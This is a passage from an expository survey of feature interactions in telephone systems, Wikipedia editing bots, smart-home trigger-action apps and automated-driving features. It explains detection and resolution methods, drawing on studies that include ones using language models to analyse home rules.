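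Suppose Bob is on a long-distance call, which now has an importance of 0.9 × 90 = 81. A local caller scores 60, so the answering machine takes the call. A second long-distance caller scores 90, so Bob hears the call-waiting tone. The same two features can therefore give different results on different occasions, and Bob can change the numbers to suit himself. Choosing the right numbers is difficult, though. Amer and colleagues introduce the example with a user who does not want interruptions during long-distance calls, but under their settings a second long-distance call still interrupts him.

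### Feature managers

Negotiation requires every feature to have an agent that can express its goals, and features already in use had none. A *feature manager* removes this requirement. It sits between the features and the telephones and can intercept messages and either block them or pass them on, so the features do not have to communicate with each other.

The manager still needs a basis for its decisions. Calder and colleagues review several early designs that used tables, prepared in advance, listing which features could safely run together. Such a table needs an entry for every pair of features, and whoever prepares it has to know what each rival company's features do. Other researchers ran each feature alone in a test network and recorded its behaviour for the manager to consult later.

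Jia and Atlee's manager, which approves or rejects the changes that features propose, does not use such tables. A company can rank emergency features highest and let users rank the rest. But features must report their intended actions accurately and in a common format, and the manager can choose only among the actions they propose. For example, it could reveal or withhold Alice's number, but it could not give her name instead unless a feature proposed that.

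### Trying the options and rolling back

Dave Marples and Evan Magill designed a manager that needs no advance description of the features. When more than one feature responds to the same event, the manager treats this as an interaction and tries out the possible responses before any of them reaches a telephone. As Reiff-Marganiec describes it, each feature runs unchanged inside a wrapper called a *cocoon*, which can copy the feature and later restore it to an earlier state.

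Suppose Carol calls Bob while he is on another call, and he has both call waiting and forwarding when busy. The manager sends the event to every cocoon and collects the responses. Call waiting responds with a tone for Bob, and forwarding responds with a connection to his secretary. The manager takes the first response and feeds it back to copies of the features, in case it triggers further responses. It repeats this until no feature responds, which completes one possible course of events. It then *rolls back*, restoring the features to their earlier state, and explores the second response in the same way.

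The result is a tree of everything that could happen next. A person or a program selects one branch, and the manager *commits* to it by sending the corresponding messages to the telephones.

The method catches cases where two features respond to one event, and cases where one feature's response triggers another. It does not address cases where one feature hides an event from another, because the second feature then gives no response for the manager to notice. The method also requires the system to be able to undo a trial. Reiff-Marganiec assumes that features' only side effects are changes to a few known variables, such as whether a line is busy. If the system cannot copy a feature, it can reset the feature and replay the earlier messages, much as a database recovers from a failure.

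Marples and Magill concentrated on detection and left the choice of branch largely to a human operator, whose decision the system could store and reuse. Their test system, DESK, also assumed that one point in the network had access to every message, which is realistic for an office exchange but not for a public network. Reiff-Marganiec set out to remove both limitations. His rules discard duplicate and undesirable branches, favor those that satisfy the most features, and then apply priorities to select one. The manager needs the meanings of the messages, but not the details of how any company's feature works internally.

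### The evidence from use

Few of these systems were used outside the laboratory. Griffeth and Velthuijsen's method ran on the Touring Machine, Bellcore's experimental multimedia network. One feature tracked a badge that the user wore, and the user's agent redirected calls to the nearest telephone. Calder and colleagues found no conclusive report of how well the negotiation worked. Mitel built the blackboard design into a product, MediaPath, which they regard as a sign of success. But they knew of no conclusive study of any run-time method in industrial use, so it is unclear how often MediaPath's agents reached a result that users liked. Pinard's *Reducing the Feature Interaction Problem in Communication Systems Using an Agent-Based Architecture* reports that another industrial design, Aphrodite, reduces some interactions and eliminates others.

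Griffeth and Velthuijsen argued that negotiation frees companies from having to know about each other's features. That is true, but Calder and colleagues point out that the agents must still be told in advance which goals interfere. In the unlisted-number example, somebody had already put "give the name" and "give the number" in the tree as two ways of identifying a caller. If a company invents a feature with a goal that isn't in the tree, the agents have no alternatives to offer, so companies still have to agree on a common vocabulary of goals.

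Negotiation would also have been expensive to add to existing networks. Features had hardly any means of communicating, so operators would have had to add agents and new connections, and the extra processing would have slowed live calls. Calder and colleagues speculate that companies held back because engineers had managed to deal with most conflicts at design time and because changing the network was too expensive.

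### When ending the call is good enough

Many run-time methods simply ended the call when they detected a conflict. Calder and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a single call costs very little, so losing one will at most annoy the people involved. Searching for a better resolution takes computing time, and a clever one may confuse users more than a disconnected call would.

The defence is reasonable if the caller can try again and get through, but weaker when the conflict comes from permanent settings. If the exchange ended every call from an unlisted number to someone who requires callers to identify themselves, Alice could never reach Bob, however often she dialled. Ending a call to the emergency services is also unacceptable, which is why Jia and Atlee let a company rank emergency-call features above the others.

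Some systems cannot safely shut down conflicting features the way a telephone system can end a call. If two features disagree about where a drone should fly, shutting both down may crash it. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) lists drones among the newer settings for feature interaction and criticises methods in which one feature completely overrides the other. In its approach, the conflicting features temporarily weaken their requirements until they are compatible. Griffeth and Velthuijsen's agents could not relax constraints in this way.

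## Wikipedia's editing bots

Telephone companies could put a manager program between the features and the telephones, but Wikipedia has none between its bots and its articles. A Wikipedia *bot* is an agent that edits pages through its own account. Its edits appear on the site as soon as it saves them.

Individual editors write and run the bots, and often name them after themselves. Cydebot, for example, belongs to a user called Cyde. Bots do repetitive work such as repairing links, checking spelling, undoing vandalism and moving articles between categories.

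Every Wikipedia page is shared state. A bot reads the current text and saves a new version, which the next editor, human or program, starts from. One bot's output becomes another's input, as with the two WordPress add-ons, but the bots run in no fixed order and can return to a page any number of times. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice about the lock, and when the lock expires, a different bot removes the notice. The two cooperate entirely through the page, and Wikipedia's software keeps every version, so researchers can see who changed what.

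### Counting the reverts

In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues used these records to study how often bots undid each other's edits between 2001 and 2010. They counted *reverts*, edits that restore an earlier version of a page. A program computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the full text, for every version of every article. If the third version of an article has the same hash as the first, whoever saved the third has reverted whoever saved the second.

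The data covered 13 language editions and 1,549 bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues left out cases where a bot reverted itself or its owner. The table gives the average number of times a bot reverted another bot over the whole period, and the share of bots' edits that were such reverts.

| Edition | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Share of bots' edits |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 185.0 | 0.6% |
| Arabic | 161.7 | 1.1% |
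| English | 104.6 | 0.2% |
| Chinese | 103.0 | 0.6% |
| Japanese | 100.4 | 0.6% |
| Hebrew | 83.9 | 0.6% |
| Spanish | 71.7 | 0.3% |
| Romanian | 70.8 | 0.5% |
| Hungarian | 66.8 | 0.4% |
| Persian | 63.8 | 0.5% |
| French | 59.3 | 0.4% |
| Czech | 59.0 | 0.5% |
| German | 24.1 | 0.4% |

Human editors of the English edition reverted other humans only about three times each. But bots edit far more than people do, and reverts of other bots made up 0.2% of bot edits there, while reverts of other humans made up 7.9% of human edits. The differences between editions also depend on how much the bots edit. German bots had far fewer reverts per bot than English ones (first column), but reverts were not a much smaller share of their edits (second column).

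Bots reverted each other more slowly than people did. The typical gap between successive reverts was about a month for a pair of bots, whereas for humans the gaps clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that this is because bots work through articles systematically and have to limit their editing speed, while people use tools that alert them to changes on pages they follow. Some pairs of bots continued to revert each other for years.

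Reverts between bots were also more often mutual than reverts between humans. In the English edition, 46% of bot pairs with any reverts had reverts both ways, compared with 9% of human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues plotted a running score for each pair, adding one when the first editor reverted the second and subtracting one for the reverse. Among English pairs with more than five reverts, the score rose quickly in one direction for 43% of human pairs but only 20% of bot pairs.

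*Even good bots fight: The case of Wikipedia* concluded that helpful bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", which wastes resources and can leave an article stuck. The researchers thought this probably happened because people create bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners. Reverts between bots were a small part of what bots do. Most were between bots that maintained links among the language editions, and the researchers believed that this conflict had ended in 2013, when Wikipedia changed how it stored those links. The press coverage was less careful. Popular Science told readers that "No one's around to police you" in its article *Wikipedia bots spent years fighting silent, tiny battles with each other*.

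### What the bots were doing

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, looked at what the reverts had changed and why. Xqbot and DarknessBot, one pair that the first team had mentioned to journalists, had both edited the page "Japan-United States relations".

That page was a *redirect*, a page that only sends readers to an article with a different title. In 2008 an editor renamed the article, replacing the hyphen in its title with a longer dash, and the old title became a redirect to the new one. In February 2009 somebody put spaces around the dash. Readers who used the original title now had to pass through two redirects, so Xqbot changed the first to point straight to the article. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect in the same way.

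DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert because it restored the exact text that Xqbot had changed. But both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and both edits were correct when they were made. The only people who might have disagreed were those who kept renaming the article, and they were following a style guide that seems to have changed between renames.

Geiger and Halfaker then collected all the reverts between bots in seven of the 13 editions, up to the end of 2016. They found 924,945, of which 561,936 were in articles. In articles, the median time between an edit and its revert was 62 days. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot did not revert the other bot on the same page.

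This seems to contradict the first study's finding that bots often revert each other in both directions, but the two teams counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues combined a pair's reverts across all articles. Two bots that repair redirects on thousands of pages will each sometimes undo the other's work, even if they never go back and forth on any one page.

Geiger and Halfaker used *edit summaries*, the short comments that editors attach to their changes, to find out what the reverts were for. The English edition requires bots to leave informative summaries. The researchers looked for recurring phrases, wrote a pattern to match each kind of task, and checked a random sample of the matching edits to see what had changed. They then refined the patterns and went back to the reverts that were still unclassified, ending up with more than 60 patterns.

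Repairs to redirects and to links between language editions made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles. The links caused reverts for much the same reason as redirects. When somebody renamed an article in one language, bots had to update the links to it in all the other editions, and change them back if somebody reversed the renaming.

Geiger and Halfaker estimated the share of genuine conflict in two ways. Their cautious estimate counted every revert they had identified as part of a conflict, could not classify, or found labelled "revert" in its summary. These made up 3.5% of the total, so they put the upper limit at 4%. Their narrower estimate kept only reverts where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on a page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

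Even the narrower figure includes 962 reverts that nobody had classified. On the other hand, a faulty bot may leave its usual edit summary while doing something else, which can hide a conflict. Both researchers had more than ten years' experience of Wikipedia, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it. They therefore knew how to interpret the records, but they may also have been inclined to defend the community. They published their code and samples of the edits so that others could check their judgements.

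### Addbot and the language links

The largest episode that Geiger and Halfaker describe came after the period covered by the first study. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia. Addbot was deleting links that dozens of bots had maintained for years. Geiger and Halfaker's chart of reverts in English articles shows only 99,694 for all of 2013, so the two figures evidently cover different sets of edits.

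Each Wikipedia article used to contain a hidden list of links to articles on the same subject in other languages. Wikidata, a central database, made these links redundant by replacing the lists with a single one that every language edition could use. Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia's German branch, wrote Addbot to remove the old links. The bot first checked whether Wikidata had an entry for the article, then deleted only the links that Wikidata already held.

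Shoreland applied for permission on 14 February, and the reviewers approved the task within two days. He also got approval from other language editions and set up a public page showing where the bot would run. Addbot completed the work as planned, and Geiger and Halfaker consider it one of the best examples of a well-coordinated bot operation.

The migration could have led bots to undo each other's work indefinitely, with one restoring missing links and another deleting redundant ones. Wikidata's links first appeared on the Hungarian Wikipedia, in January 2013. Aude, Mono and Jarry1250 (2013) reported in *Intermittent outages planned, first Wikidata client deployment* that Hungarian editors were reluctant to delete the old links because bots that did not use Wikidata might put them back. The Italian and Hebrew editions followed, and Jarry1250 (2013) described the same worry there in *Wikidata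 team targets English Wikipedia deployment*.

Wikipedia's *Wikidata interwiki RFC*, a request for comment from January 2013, proposed contacting the owners of the older bots and, if necessary, blocking bots that continued to restore links. It also proposed banning edits that only removed links, but editors did not reach agreement. According to one editor's account in Wikipedia's *Talk:Wikidata/Archive 1*, a separate discussion about locking bots that still added old-style links reached agreement after only 14 hours. Another editor objected to how the decision had been made, complaining that the English community as a whole had never agreed to remove the links. Addbot was still doing what its reviewers had approved.

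### Mathbot and FrescoBot

One conflict that Geiger and Halfaker judged genuine was over how two bots wrote links. On Wikipedia, `[[Xenocrates]]` links to the article about the philosopher Xenocrates. An editor can make the link display different words by adding them after a vertical bar. Writing `[[Xenocrates | Xenocrates]]` is pointless because it displays the same word as the shorter form.

Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and wrote its links in the long form. FrescoBot looked for links that repeated the same words on both sides of the bar, and shortened them. The exchange went like this:

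1. Mathbot finds an article in one of the mathematics categories and adds it to a list as `[[Xenocrates | Xenocrates]]`.
2. FrescoBot, which runs every month or two, reaches the list and shortens the link to `[[Xenocrates]]`.
3. Mathbot makes its next daily update and puts the longer version back.
4. FrescoBot shortens the link again on its next run, and the cycle repeats.

The bots reverted each other's edits 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. Then somebody raised the conflict on a talk page, where editors discuss problems, and a developer fixed it.

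The case meets Calder and colleagues' formal test for an interaction. Mathbot kept the lists complete throughout, as it was supposed to. FrescoBot was supposed to remove the repetition from links, and its corrections would have lasted without Mathbot, but with both bots running, most lasted no more than a day. As with the two copies of Call ASAP, the owners' wishes did not conflict and neither program had a rule for stopping. Readers saw the same link in either form, which may be why nobody noticed for two and a half years.

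A faster conflict, in July 2016, attracted attention much sooner. Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead, in edits its summaries described as "rescuing" sources. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put the missing part back, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. The two bots made 41 reverts in four days on an article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations, and 396 in total across 15 pages. Several editors complained to Cyberbot II's owner, who switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

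In other cases the programs worked correctly but people had given them conflicting instructions. In August 2009, editors decided to rename a category of Super Nintendo games, and an administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles to the new name. The administrator forgot to remove an old redirect that caused another bot, RussBot, to move them back. The bots moved the articles back and forth until RussBot's developer, who was watching it closely, noticed and removed the redirect.

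Mathbot was also involved in a dispute that no programmer could settle alone. Its lists linked to redirects and to *disambiguation pages*, which help readers choose between subjects with the same name. Editors who worked on mathematics found these links useful, but Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged them, and other bots kept replacing them. The bots' owners and dozens of other people argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before agreeing that the public lists would follow the guidelines and that Mathbot would keep separate lists for the mathematics editors. People had to invent this arrangement, which neither side had started with, whereas Griffeth and Velthuijsen's negotiating agents found such arrangements themselves.

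### When a revert is a conflict

A log of one agent undoing another's work is not proof that anything went wrong. DarknessBot's change to the redirect and FrescoBot's change to the list look the same in the first study's data because each bot restored an earlier version of a page that another bot had edited.

The cases differ in whether there was a new reason for the change. An editor had renamed the article between Xqbot's edit and DarknessBot's. Wikidata had made the links redundant before Addbot deleted them, and a lock expires before a bot removes the notice about it. In these wanted interactions, the second bot's job is to undo the first bot's work when circumstances change. Nothing relevant had changed between Mathbot's edits and FrescoBot's, and each bot was responding only to the other's edits. Comparing hashes of an article's text cannot detect this difference, because the reason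 for an edit often lies elsewhere, such as on another page or in a policy discussion.

Counting reverts can also miss conflicts. The hash method detects a revert only if the whole page returns to an earlier state. If Mathbot added a new mathematician in the same edit that lengthened an old link, the page would not match any earlier version, and the method would not count the edit as a revert. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that counting partial reverts might reveal more cases.

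Reverts are still a good reason to investigate. Newcomb and Mangane, in *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, examined four bots' edits to the English Wikipedia from three weeks of January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. Cyberbot I, for example, mostly reverted itself, because it repeatedly cleared and refilled tables of statistics. But people had reverted another bot, RonBot, more than 400 times, which led Newcomb and Mangane to discover a fault in how it labelled footballers. It had been marking them as having no declared position when their articles already gave one.

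Much of the first study still holds after the correction. Nobody has overturned its counts of reverts, and its finding that exchanges between bots are slow fits how long the Mathbot loop lasted. The study also covers the Arabic, Czech, Hebrew, Hungarian, Persian and Romanian editions, which Geiger and Halfaker did not examine. Their explanation probably applies there too, because Tsvetkova and colleagues found that the same link bots made most of the reverts in every edition. Geiger and Halfaker's own cases confirm that simple, well-meant programs can get into unintended loops. But the first study does not establish that such loops were common, or that Wikipedia had lost control of its bots.

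### Approval, trials and blocking

The English Wikipedia has had a Bot Approvals Group in some form since 2004. Its bot policy requires an owner to get approval for each new task before a bot starts it. The owner states precisely what the bot will do and points to discussions showing that other editors want it done. Anyone can ask questions or object.

The group then usually allows a short trial, during which the owner must check the bot's edits and repair any mistakes. An editor in Wikipedia's *Bot policy/Archive 23* (2008) put the usual length at 50 or 100 edits. The group may skip the trial for a simple, uncontroversial task, especially if it trusts the owner.

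Unlike testing a program in isolation, this trial before release takes place on real pages while other bots are running, so it can expose interactions as well as ordinary bugs. Reviewers can also ask how a new bot will work alongside existing ones. In April 2013, the owner of Hazard-Bot applied to deal with old language links, including any that Addbot had left behind. A reviewer replied that Addbot and another bot were already doing this and asked how the new bot would handle edit conflicts (Wikipedia, *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18*, 2013).

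But a short trial can reveal only interactions that happen quickly. A trial of Mathbot that lasted a few days would probably have ended before FrescoBot's next visit. Reviewers also cannot consider every combination. The first study's data on reverts in the English edition include 319 bots, which make 50,721 possible pairs, and a new bot may conflict with one written years later. The group approves a task rather than a fixed program, and owners can make small changes to the code without another review, so a successful trial does not guarantee that later versions will work. Reviewers also could not have learned from any trial that an administrator would forget to remove a redirect.

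Some of the policy's general rules can prevent conflicts without anyone having to predict them. Bots may remove language links only if Wikidata already has them. Bots should not normally make edits that have no visible effect for readers, unless they are also making a more substantial change. FrescoBot's shortening of links seems to fall under that restriction. Under the policy, undoing such an edit is itself an edit of the same kind, and editors should contact the bot's owner instead.

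Many bots have a stop button for problems that appear after approval. The Approvals Group can also withdraw its permission, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Editors can then repair the damage because Wikipedia keeps the old versions of its pages. Geiger and Halfaker found no genuine conflict between bots that Wikipedia's editors had not already noticed and resolved. That is reassuring about the conflicts in their data, but the controls depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a monthly change to an invisible part of a link was hard to see.

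## Smart-home apps that affect each other through the house

Smart-home apps share state, much of it physical, such as the temperature of a room. Unlike Wikipedia, which records who made each change to a page, a thermometer does not record what warmed the air.

Most of these apps follow *trigger-action* rules, which have a trigger (motion in the hall), often a condition (only after sunset) and an action (turn on the light). A hub or an online service receives the sensors' readings and sends commands to the devices. Samsung's SmartThings and the open-source platforms openHAB and Home Assistant work this way. *SmartHomeSecure* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two million households use Home Assistant.

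A household can easily end up with rules by several authors. Someone might install an official app from SmartThings, copy another from a forum, and write a few rules on IFTTT ("if this, then that"), a service that connects products from different companies. An app's author cannot know which other apps a household will run, where it will put its devices or what thresholds it will set.

### A heater, a window and an empty house

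Researchers often use an example with two apps. One turns on a heater after 18:00, and the other opens a window when the temperature exceeds 85°F (about 29°C). These settings appear in *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023). "IoT" stands for "Internet of things", meaning everyday devices connected to a network. According to *TAPFixer* (2024), a heater raises the temperature by 1°C every 10 to 15 minutes.

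Suppose the room is at 72°F, the owner is working late, and the heater has no thermostat to cut it off:

1. At 18:00 the first app turns on the heater.
2. The room has to warm by 13°F, or about 7.2°C, to reach the window's threshold. At a steady rate this takes between 72 and 108 minutes.
3. Some time between 19:12 and 19:48 the temperature passes 85°F. The sensor reports this to the hub, and the second app opens the window.
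4. The window is now open in an empty house, and a burglar can climb in.

The heater app and the window app exchanged no messages, and neither app's code referred to the device the other controlled. The only link between them was the air in the room. Both apps worked as specified, but neither specification included the owner's wish that the windows stay shut while nobody was home.

If the first app turns the heater on whenever the room is cold, the two apps can form a loop. The open window cools the room, the heater comes back on, and the window opens again. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) uses this loop as an example of wasted energy. Like Mathbot and FrescoBot, the two apps keep undoing each other's work.

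*On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018) suggests that the window app should open the window only if a sensor detects somebody at home. *IOTSAFE* (Ding, Hu and Cheng, 2021) points out that a robot vacuum cleaner can defeat such a safeguard. In its example, the vacuum starts at noon and sets off a motion sensor. Another app treats the motion as a sign that somebody is home and switches the house to "stay" mode. The window can then open even though the house is empty. The safeguard worked until the household added a vacuum. Jia and Atlee warned about this kind of three-way conflict.

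### Three ways for apps to interact

The simplest interaction occurs when two apps command the same device. For example, one app turns on the air conditioning when a room is hot, and an energy-saving app turns it off. Anyone who reads both apps' rules can see that they may clash.

Apps also interact when one app's action triggers another. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2021) describes an app that turns on the lights when it detects smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on. Together they can trap people in a fire. The apps are linked through software, since both refer to the same light.

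One app can also stop another from acting. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes how researchers wrote five apps that each seemed useful and installed them together on SmartThings. One of them, NightCare, disabled another, BurglarFinder, so a burglar could have entered without setting off an alert. SmartThings had no way to detect or handle such interference.

The heater and the window interact differently, through a physical quantity that one app changes and the other measures. The two rules have no device in common, so comparing their text does not reveal the link. The timing also varies. A lamp affects a light sensor immediately, but a toaster must run for a long time before it sets off a smoke alarm.

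Physical effects can also add up. In a house that Ozmen and colleagues studied, the air conditioner, washing machine and dryer together made enough noise to trigger an app that calls the owner when it detects a sound. None was loud enough to do this alone, so testing each appliance separately with the sound app would not have revealed the problem.

### How analysis tools find interactions

Tools that look for these interactions before anything goes wrong generally work in four steps. They extract each app's rules from its code, join the rules into one model, add the physical links, and check the model against safety properties. Li, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *From Ideal to Real*, write the property that the heater and window violate as

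□(HomeMode = Away → Window = Closed)

where □ means "always" and → means "implies".

*Soteria* (2018) describes a tool that extracts a state machine from each SmartThings app and uses model checking to look for violations. It can check one app or several running together, and the researchers applied it to 65 apps, 35 official and 30 from a user forum. A similar tool, IoTSan, also checks groups of apps. Ding and colleagues note that both tools mainly find interactions through software, such as when two apps change the same device.

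Ding and Hu built IoTMon to find the physical ones. It reads an app's code to extract the trigger and the action, and it reads the app's English description to work out which physical quantities are involved. From the descriptions of the official SmartThings apps it collected 217 keywords and grouped similar ones together. The researchers ended up with seven physical channels: temperature, humidity, illumination, location, motion, smoke and water leakage. The tool then joins any action that affects one of these to any trigger that measures it. For the heater and the window, the result is

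18:00 → heater on → temperature → above 85°F → window open

Ding and Hu studied 185 official apps but could use only 135, since most of the rest were device drivers or services with no physical rules. The 135 apps formed 162 different chains. Their tool, IoTMon, scored each chain by how much it differed from the behaviour of single official apps, which they assumed to be safe. It flagged 48 chains as risky. Ding and Hu examined these by hand and judged 37 to be truly risky.

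These figures describe what could happen if a household installed the right combination of apps. They do not show how often it happens, because no household runs all 135, and a heater in the bedroom may never affect a thermometer in the kitchen. The score measures how unusual a chain is, which is only a rough guide to danger, because a common combination of apps can still let a burglar in.

### Who lists the physical links

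The heater app's code does not specify that the heater warms the air, so somebody has to supply that fact. The tool raises false alarms if its list of physical links includes links that do not exist, and it misses interactions if the list leaves out real ones.

IoTMon relied on word similarity, which sometimes caused errors. It linked an app called "coffee after shower" to humidity because "shower" and "humidity" have related meanings. Many apps also request control of a "switch" without specifying what it will be connected to. IoTMon linked these apps to devices they would never control in practice, which caused most of its false alarms.

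Lists written by hand have gaps too. *TAPFixer* models nine physical quantities but assumes that no device can affect motion, which excludes the robot vacuum. A model can also include a correct link but get its speed wrong. Ozmen and colleagues report that another tool, iRuler, modelled a heater as warming a room by 1°C in eight hours. At that rate, the heater in the example would take about 58 hours to warm the room enough to open the window, so a check covering a single evening would miss the problem.

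Ding and colleagues compared IoTMon's predictions with the behaviour of real devices. In one three-room test home running 21 apps, IoTMon predicted 130 physical links, but tests with the devices found only 39. IoTMon had missed 17 of those, including a coffee machine that raised the humidity and a television that affected a light sensor. Ding and colleagues reported 91 false alarms, which is 130 minus 39. But if 17 of the 39 real links were not predicted, only 22 of the predictions were right and 108 were wrong.

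A resident who receives a hundred warnings about links that do not exist will probably ignore warnings about real links too. A list that is too long may therefore not be the safer choice for a cautious designer, even though a false alarm seems less dangerous than an open window.

### Measuring the links in the house

One solution is to measure the links. IoTSafe, the system that Ding and colleagues built, turns on devices and records which sensors respond. It does not test devices that the resident considers risky, and learns about those from everyday use instead. For gradual effects such as heating, it also fits a simple physical model:

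ΔT = P × Δt / β

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, P is the heater's power, Δt is how long it runs, and β is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree. After estimating these values from earlier readings, the system can predict when the room will become too hot.

Prediction is useful because cheap sensors may report only once every eight minutes, or once an hour, and a heater keeps giving off heat after it is switched off. In one example, an app turns off a nursery heater at 82°F, but the room still reaches 85°F and stays there for about half an hour. IoTSafe can predict this rise and turn the heater off earlier. It predicted risky situations that develop gradually with nearly 96% accuracy.

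Ozmen and colleagues went further with IoTSeer, which combines the effects of several devices. After about 30 minutes of measurements per device, it simulates the home with different device starting times and gives each run a *robustness* score, which is positive while a safety property holds and negative when it fails. It repeatedly changes the starting times to lower the score. This search can find a violation but, unlike a complete model check, cannot prove that none exists.

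Ozmen and colleagues tested IoTSeer in a real house with 14 controllable devices, six sensors and 39 apps. It found 16 violations, all of which they reproduced with the actual devices. In five, the robot vacuum set off apps meant to respond to people, including one that unlocked a door. They estimated that IoTMon would have found two of the 16 violations and raised 18 false alarms, that IoTSafe would have found two with no false alarms, and that iRuler would have found none.

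IoTSeer's advantage over IoTMon and IoTSafe came largely from checking more properties. Fourteen of the 16 violations involved a new kind of property that Ozmen and colleagues had introduced, such as that a vacuum's movement must not trigger an app intended for people. The older tools did not check for these properties, which required somebody to decide which effects of each device were intended. IoTMon and IoTSafe would both have found the other two violations, which broke more conventional rules. The difference in false alarms between IoTMon and IoTSafe is better evidence that measurement helps.

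Measured links also go out of date when devices move. When the researchers moved the television and two sensors, three of the links that had caused violations disappeared and two new ones appeared. IoTSeer can adjust its model by estimating the new distances from wireless signal strength. It correctly identified the changed links, although a large enough error in the estimated distance could make it miss one.

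Finding an interaction still leaves the question of how to handle it. A telephone exchange could end a call when features conflicted, but a house may have no equally safe option. Ozmen and colleagues point out that a run-time monitor that keeps a door locked while the owner is out could also keep it locked during a fire.

### Language models as analysts

Since 2025, researchers have tried giving the rules to large language models, which can read different formats and ordinary descriptions. *Cracking IoT Security* (Quantrill, Khajehnouri and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with a conventional analysis tool on openHAB rules. The models did fairly well at understanding what an action or condition meant, but were much less accurate at reasoning across several rules, especially after the researchers rewrote the rules in a different form. The conventional tool's results remained stable.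 The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

Marghalani and colleagues tested whether a language model does better with a map of the home. Their system, SHACR, stores the devices, rooms and rules in a graph, with links such as "the vacuum affects the motion sensor". They tested it on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, and 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict. The table shows the results for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

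| What the model received | Conflicting rules found (of 88) | Harmless rules flagged (of 115) |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rules | 42 | 14 |
| Text and seven worked examples | 53 | 19 |
| Graph | 70 | 20 |
| Graph and seven worked examples | 79 | 0 |

For comparison, the researchers rebuilt IoTC², a 2019 tool that looks only for contradictory commands. It found 38 conflicting rules and also flagged 14 harmless ones, so the language model was barely better when it had only the text. Most of the improvement came from the graph, another list of physical links, which SHACR compiles from device documentation and the text of the rules, not from measurements in homes.

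Interactions through the environment, like the one between the heater and the window, were still the hardest to find. With the graph but no examples, the model found only 16 of 31, compared with 34 of 38 direct contradictions. Marghalani and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score for false alarms is probably optimistic, because four of the seven examples targeted mistakes that the system had made on the same set of apartments. The apartments averaged about three rules each, far fewer than the 39 apps in Ozmen and colleagues' house.

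Detection has improved since 2018 in at least one respect, because tools that measure a home's physical links avoid many of the false alarms that IoTMon produced. It is harder to tell how much language models have added. Marghalani and colleagues knew of no public benchmark for conflicts in large smart buildings, so they made their own. Each team has used different apps, homes and definitions of a conflict, so their scores cannot be compared to show a trend.

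Less progress seems to have reached residents. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 190 discussions among Home Assistant users, in which existing tools detected at most 14 of 129 faulty configurations and repaired none. Their own system, which uses language models to repair configuration files, fixed 87% to 93% of the errors they had inserted. These were mistakes in the form of the file, such as wrong indentation, and a file containing the heater and window rules could have no such mistakes.

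### Language models in control

A language model can also run the home. In *SimuHome*, Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a simulated home where devices gradually change the temperature and humidity. They tested 18 language-model agents on 600 tasks, including answering questions about the home and controlling its devices. The agents had the most difficulty scheduling a series of device commands.

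Such an agent is a problem for tools that extract rules from code, because it may not choose its actions until a request arrives. Li and colleagues address a similar problem with human residents, who also open windows and turn on heaters unpredictably. In their simulation, a language model plays the resident, and a checker looks for violations of ten safety rules, including the one about windows. The model's instructions include a reminder to consider security and specify which temperatures are too high or too low, so it may behave more carefully than a real person.

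Seo and colleagues suggest that an agent could try its actions in a fast simulation before carrying them out. Marples and Magill's telephone manager similarly tried each feature's response before committing to one. A simulation of a home would have to include the right physical effects. An agent that tested the heater in a simulation without the window app, or with the wrong rate of warming, would not foresee the window opening and would still leave the house open.

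## Driver-assistance features in cars

A car's driver-assistance features often send commands to the same brakes and throttle, although separate teams may have developed them. Bocovich and Atlee (2014) report in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* that the braking controllers in the 2010 Toyota Prius interacted badly, which reduced drivers' ability to brake and led to crashes and injuries.

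*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) studies two self-driving systems from the company IEE with the same four features. *Adaptive cruise control* keeps a safe distance from the car ahead and matches its speed. *Traffic-sign recognition* makes the car obey signs. *Pedestrian protection* brakes for people, and *automatic emergency braking* brakes for other obstacles. Once the road is clear, the last two accelerate the car back to its earlier speed.

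At every time step, each feature reads the sensors and issues its commands. An *integration component* then selects which commands reach the brakes, throttle and steering, using *integration rules* that specify which feature has priority under given conditions. For example, if a pedestrian steps out while cruise control is accelerating, a rule can give pedestrian protection priority.

In other conflicts, which feature should take priority depends on the situation. Suppose a traffic light is about to turn red and the car ahead speeds up to get through. Cruise control commands acceleration and sign recognition commands braking. Braking is right only if the car can stop safely, which depends on its speed, the weather and the distance to the car behind.

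### A failure step by step

The same group describes a conflict over a speed limit in a follow-up, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020). In simplified form, the component checks two rules in this order and applies the first that fits:

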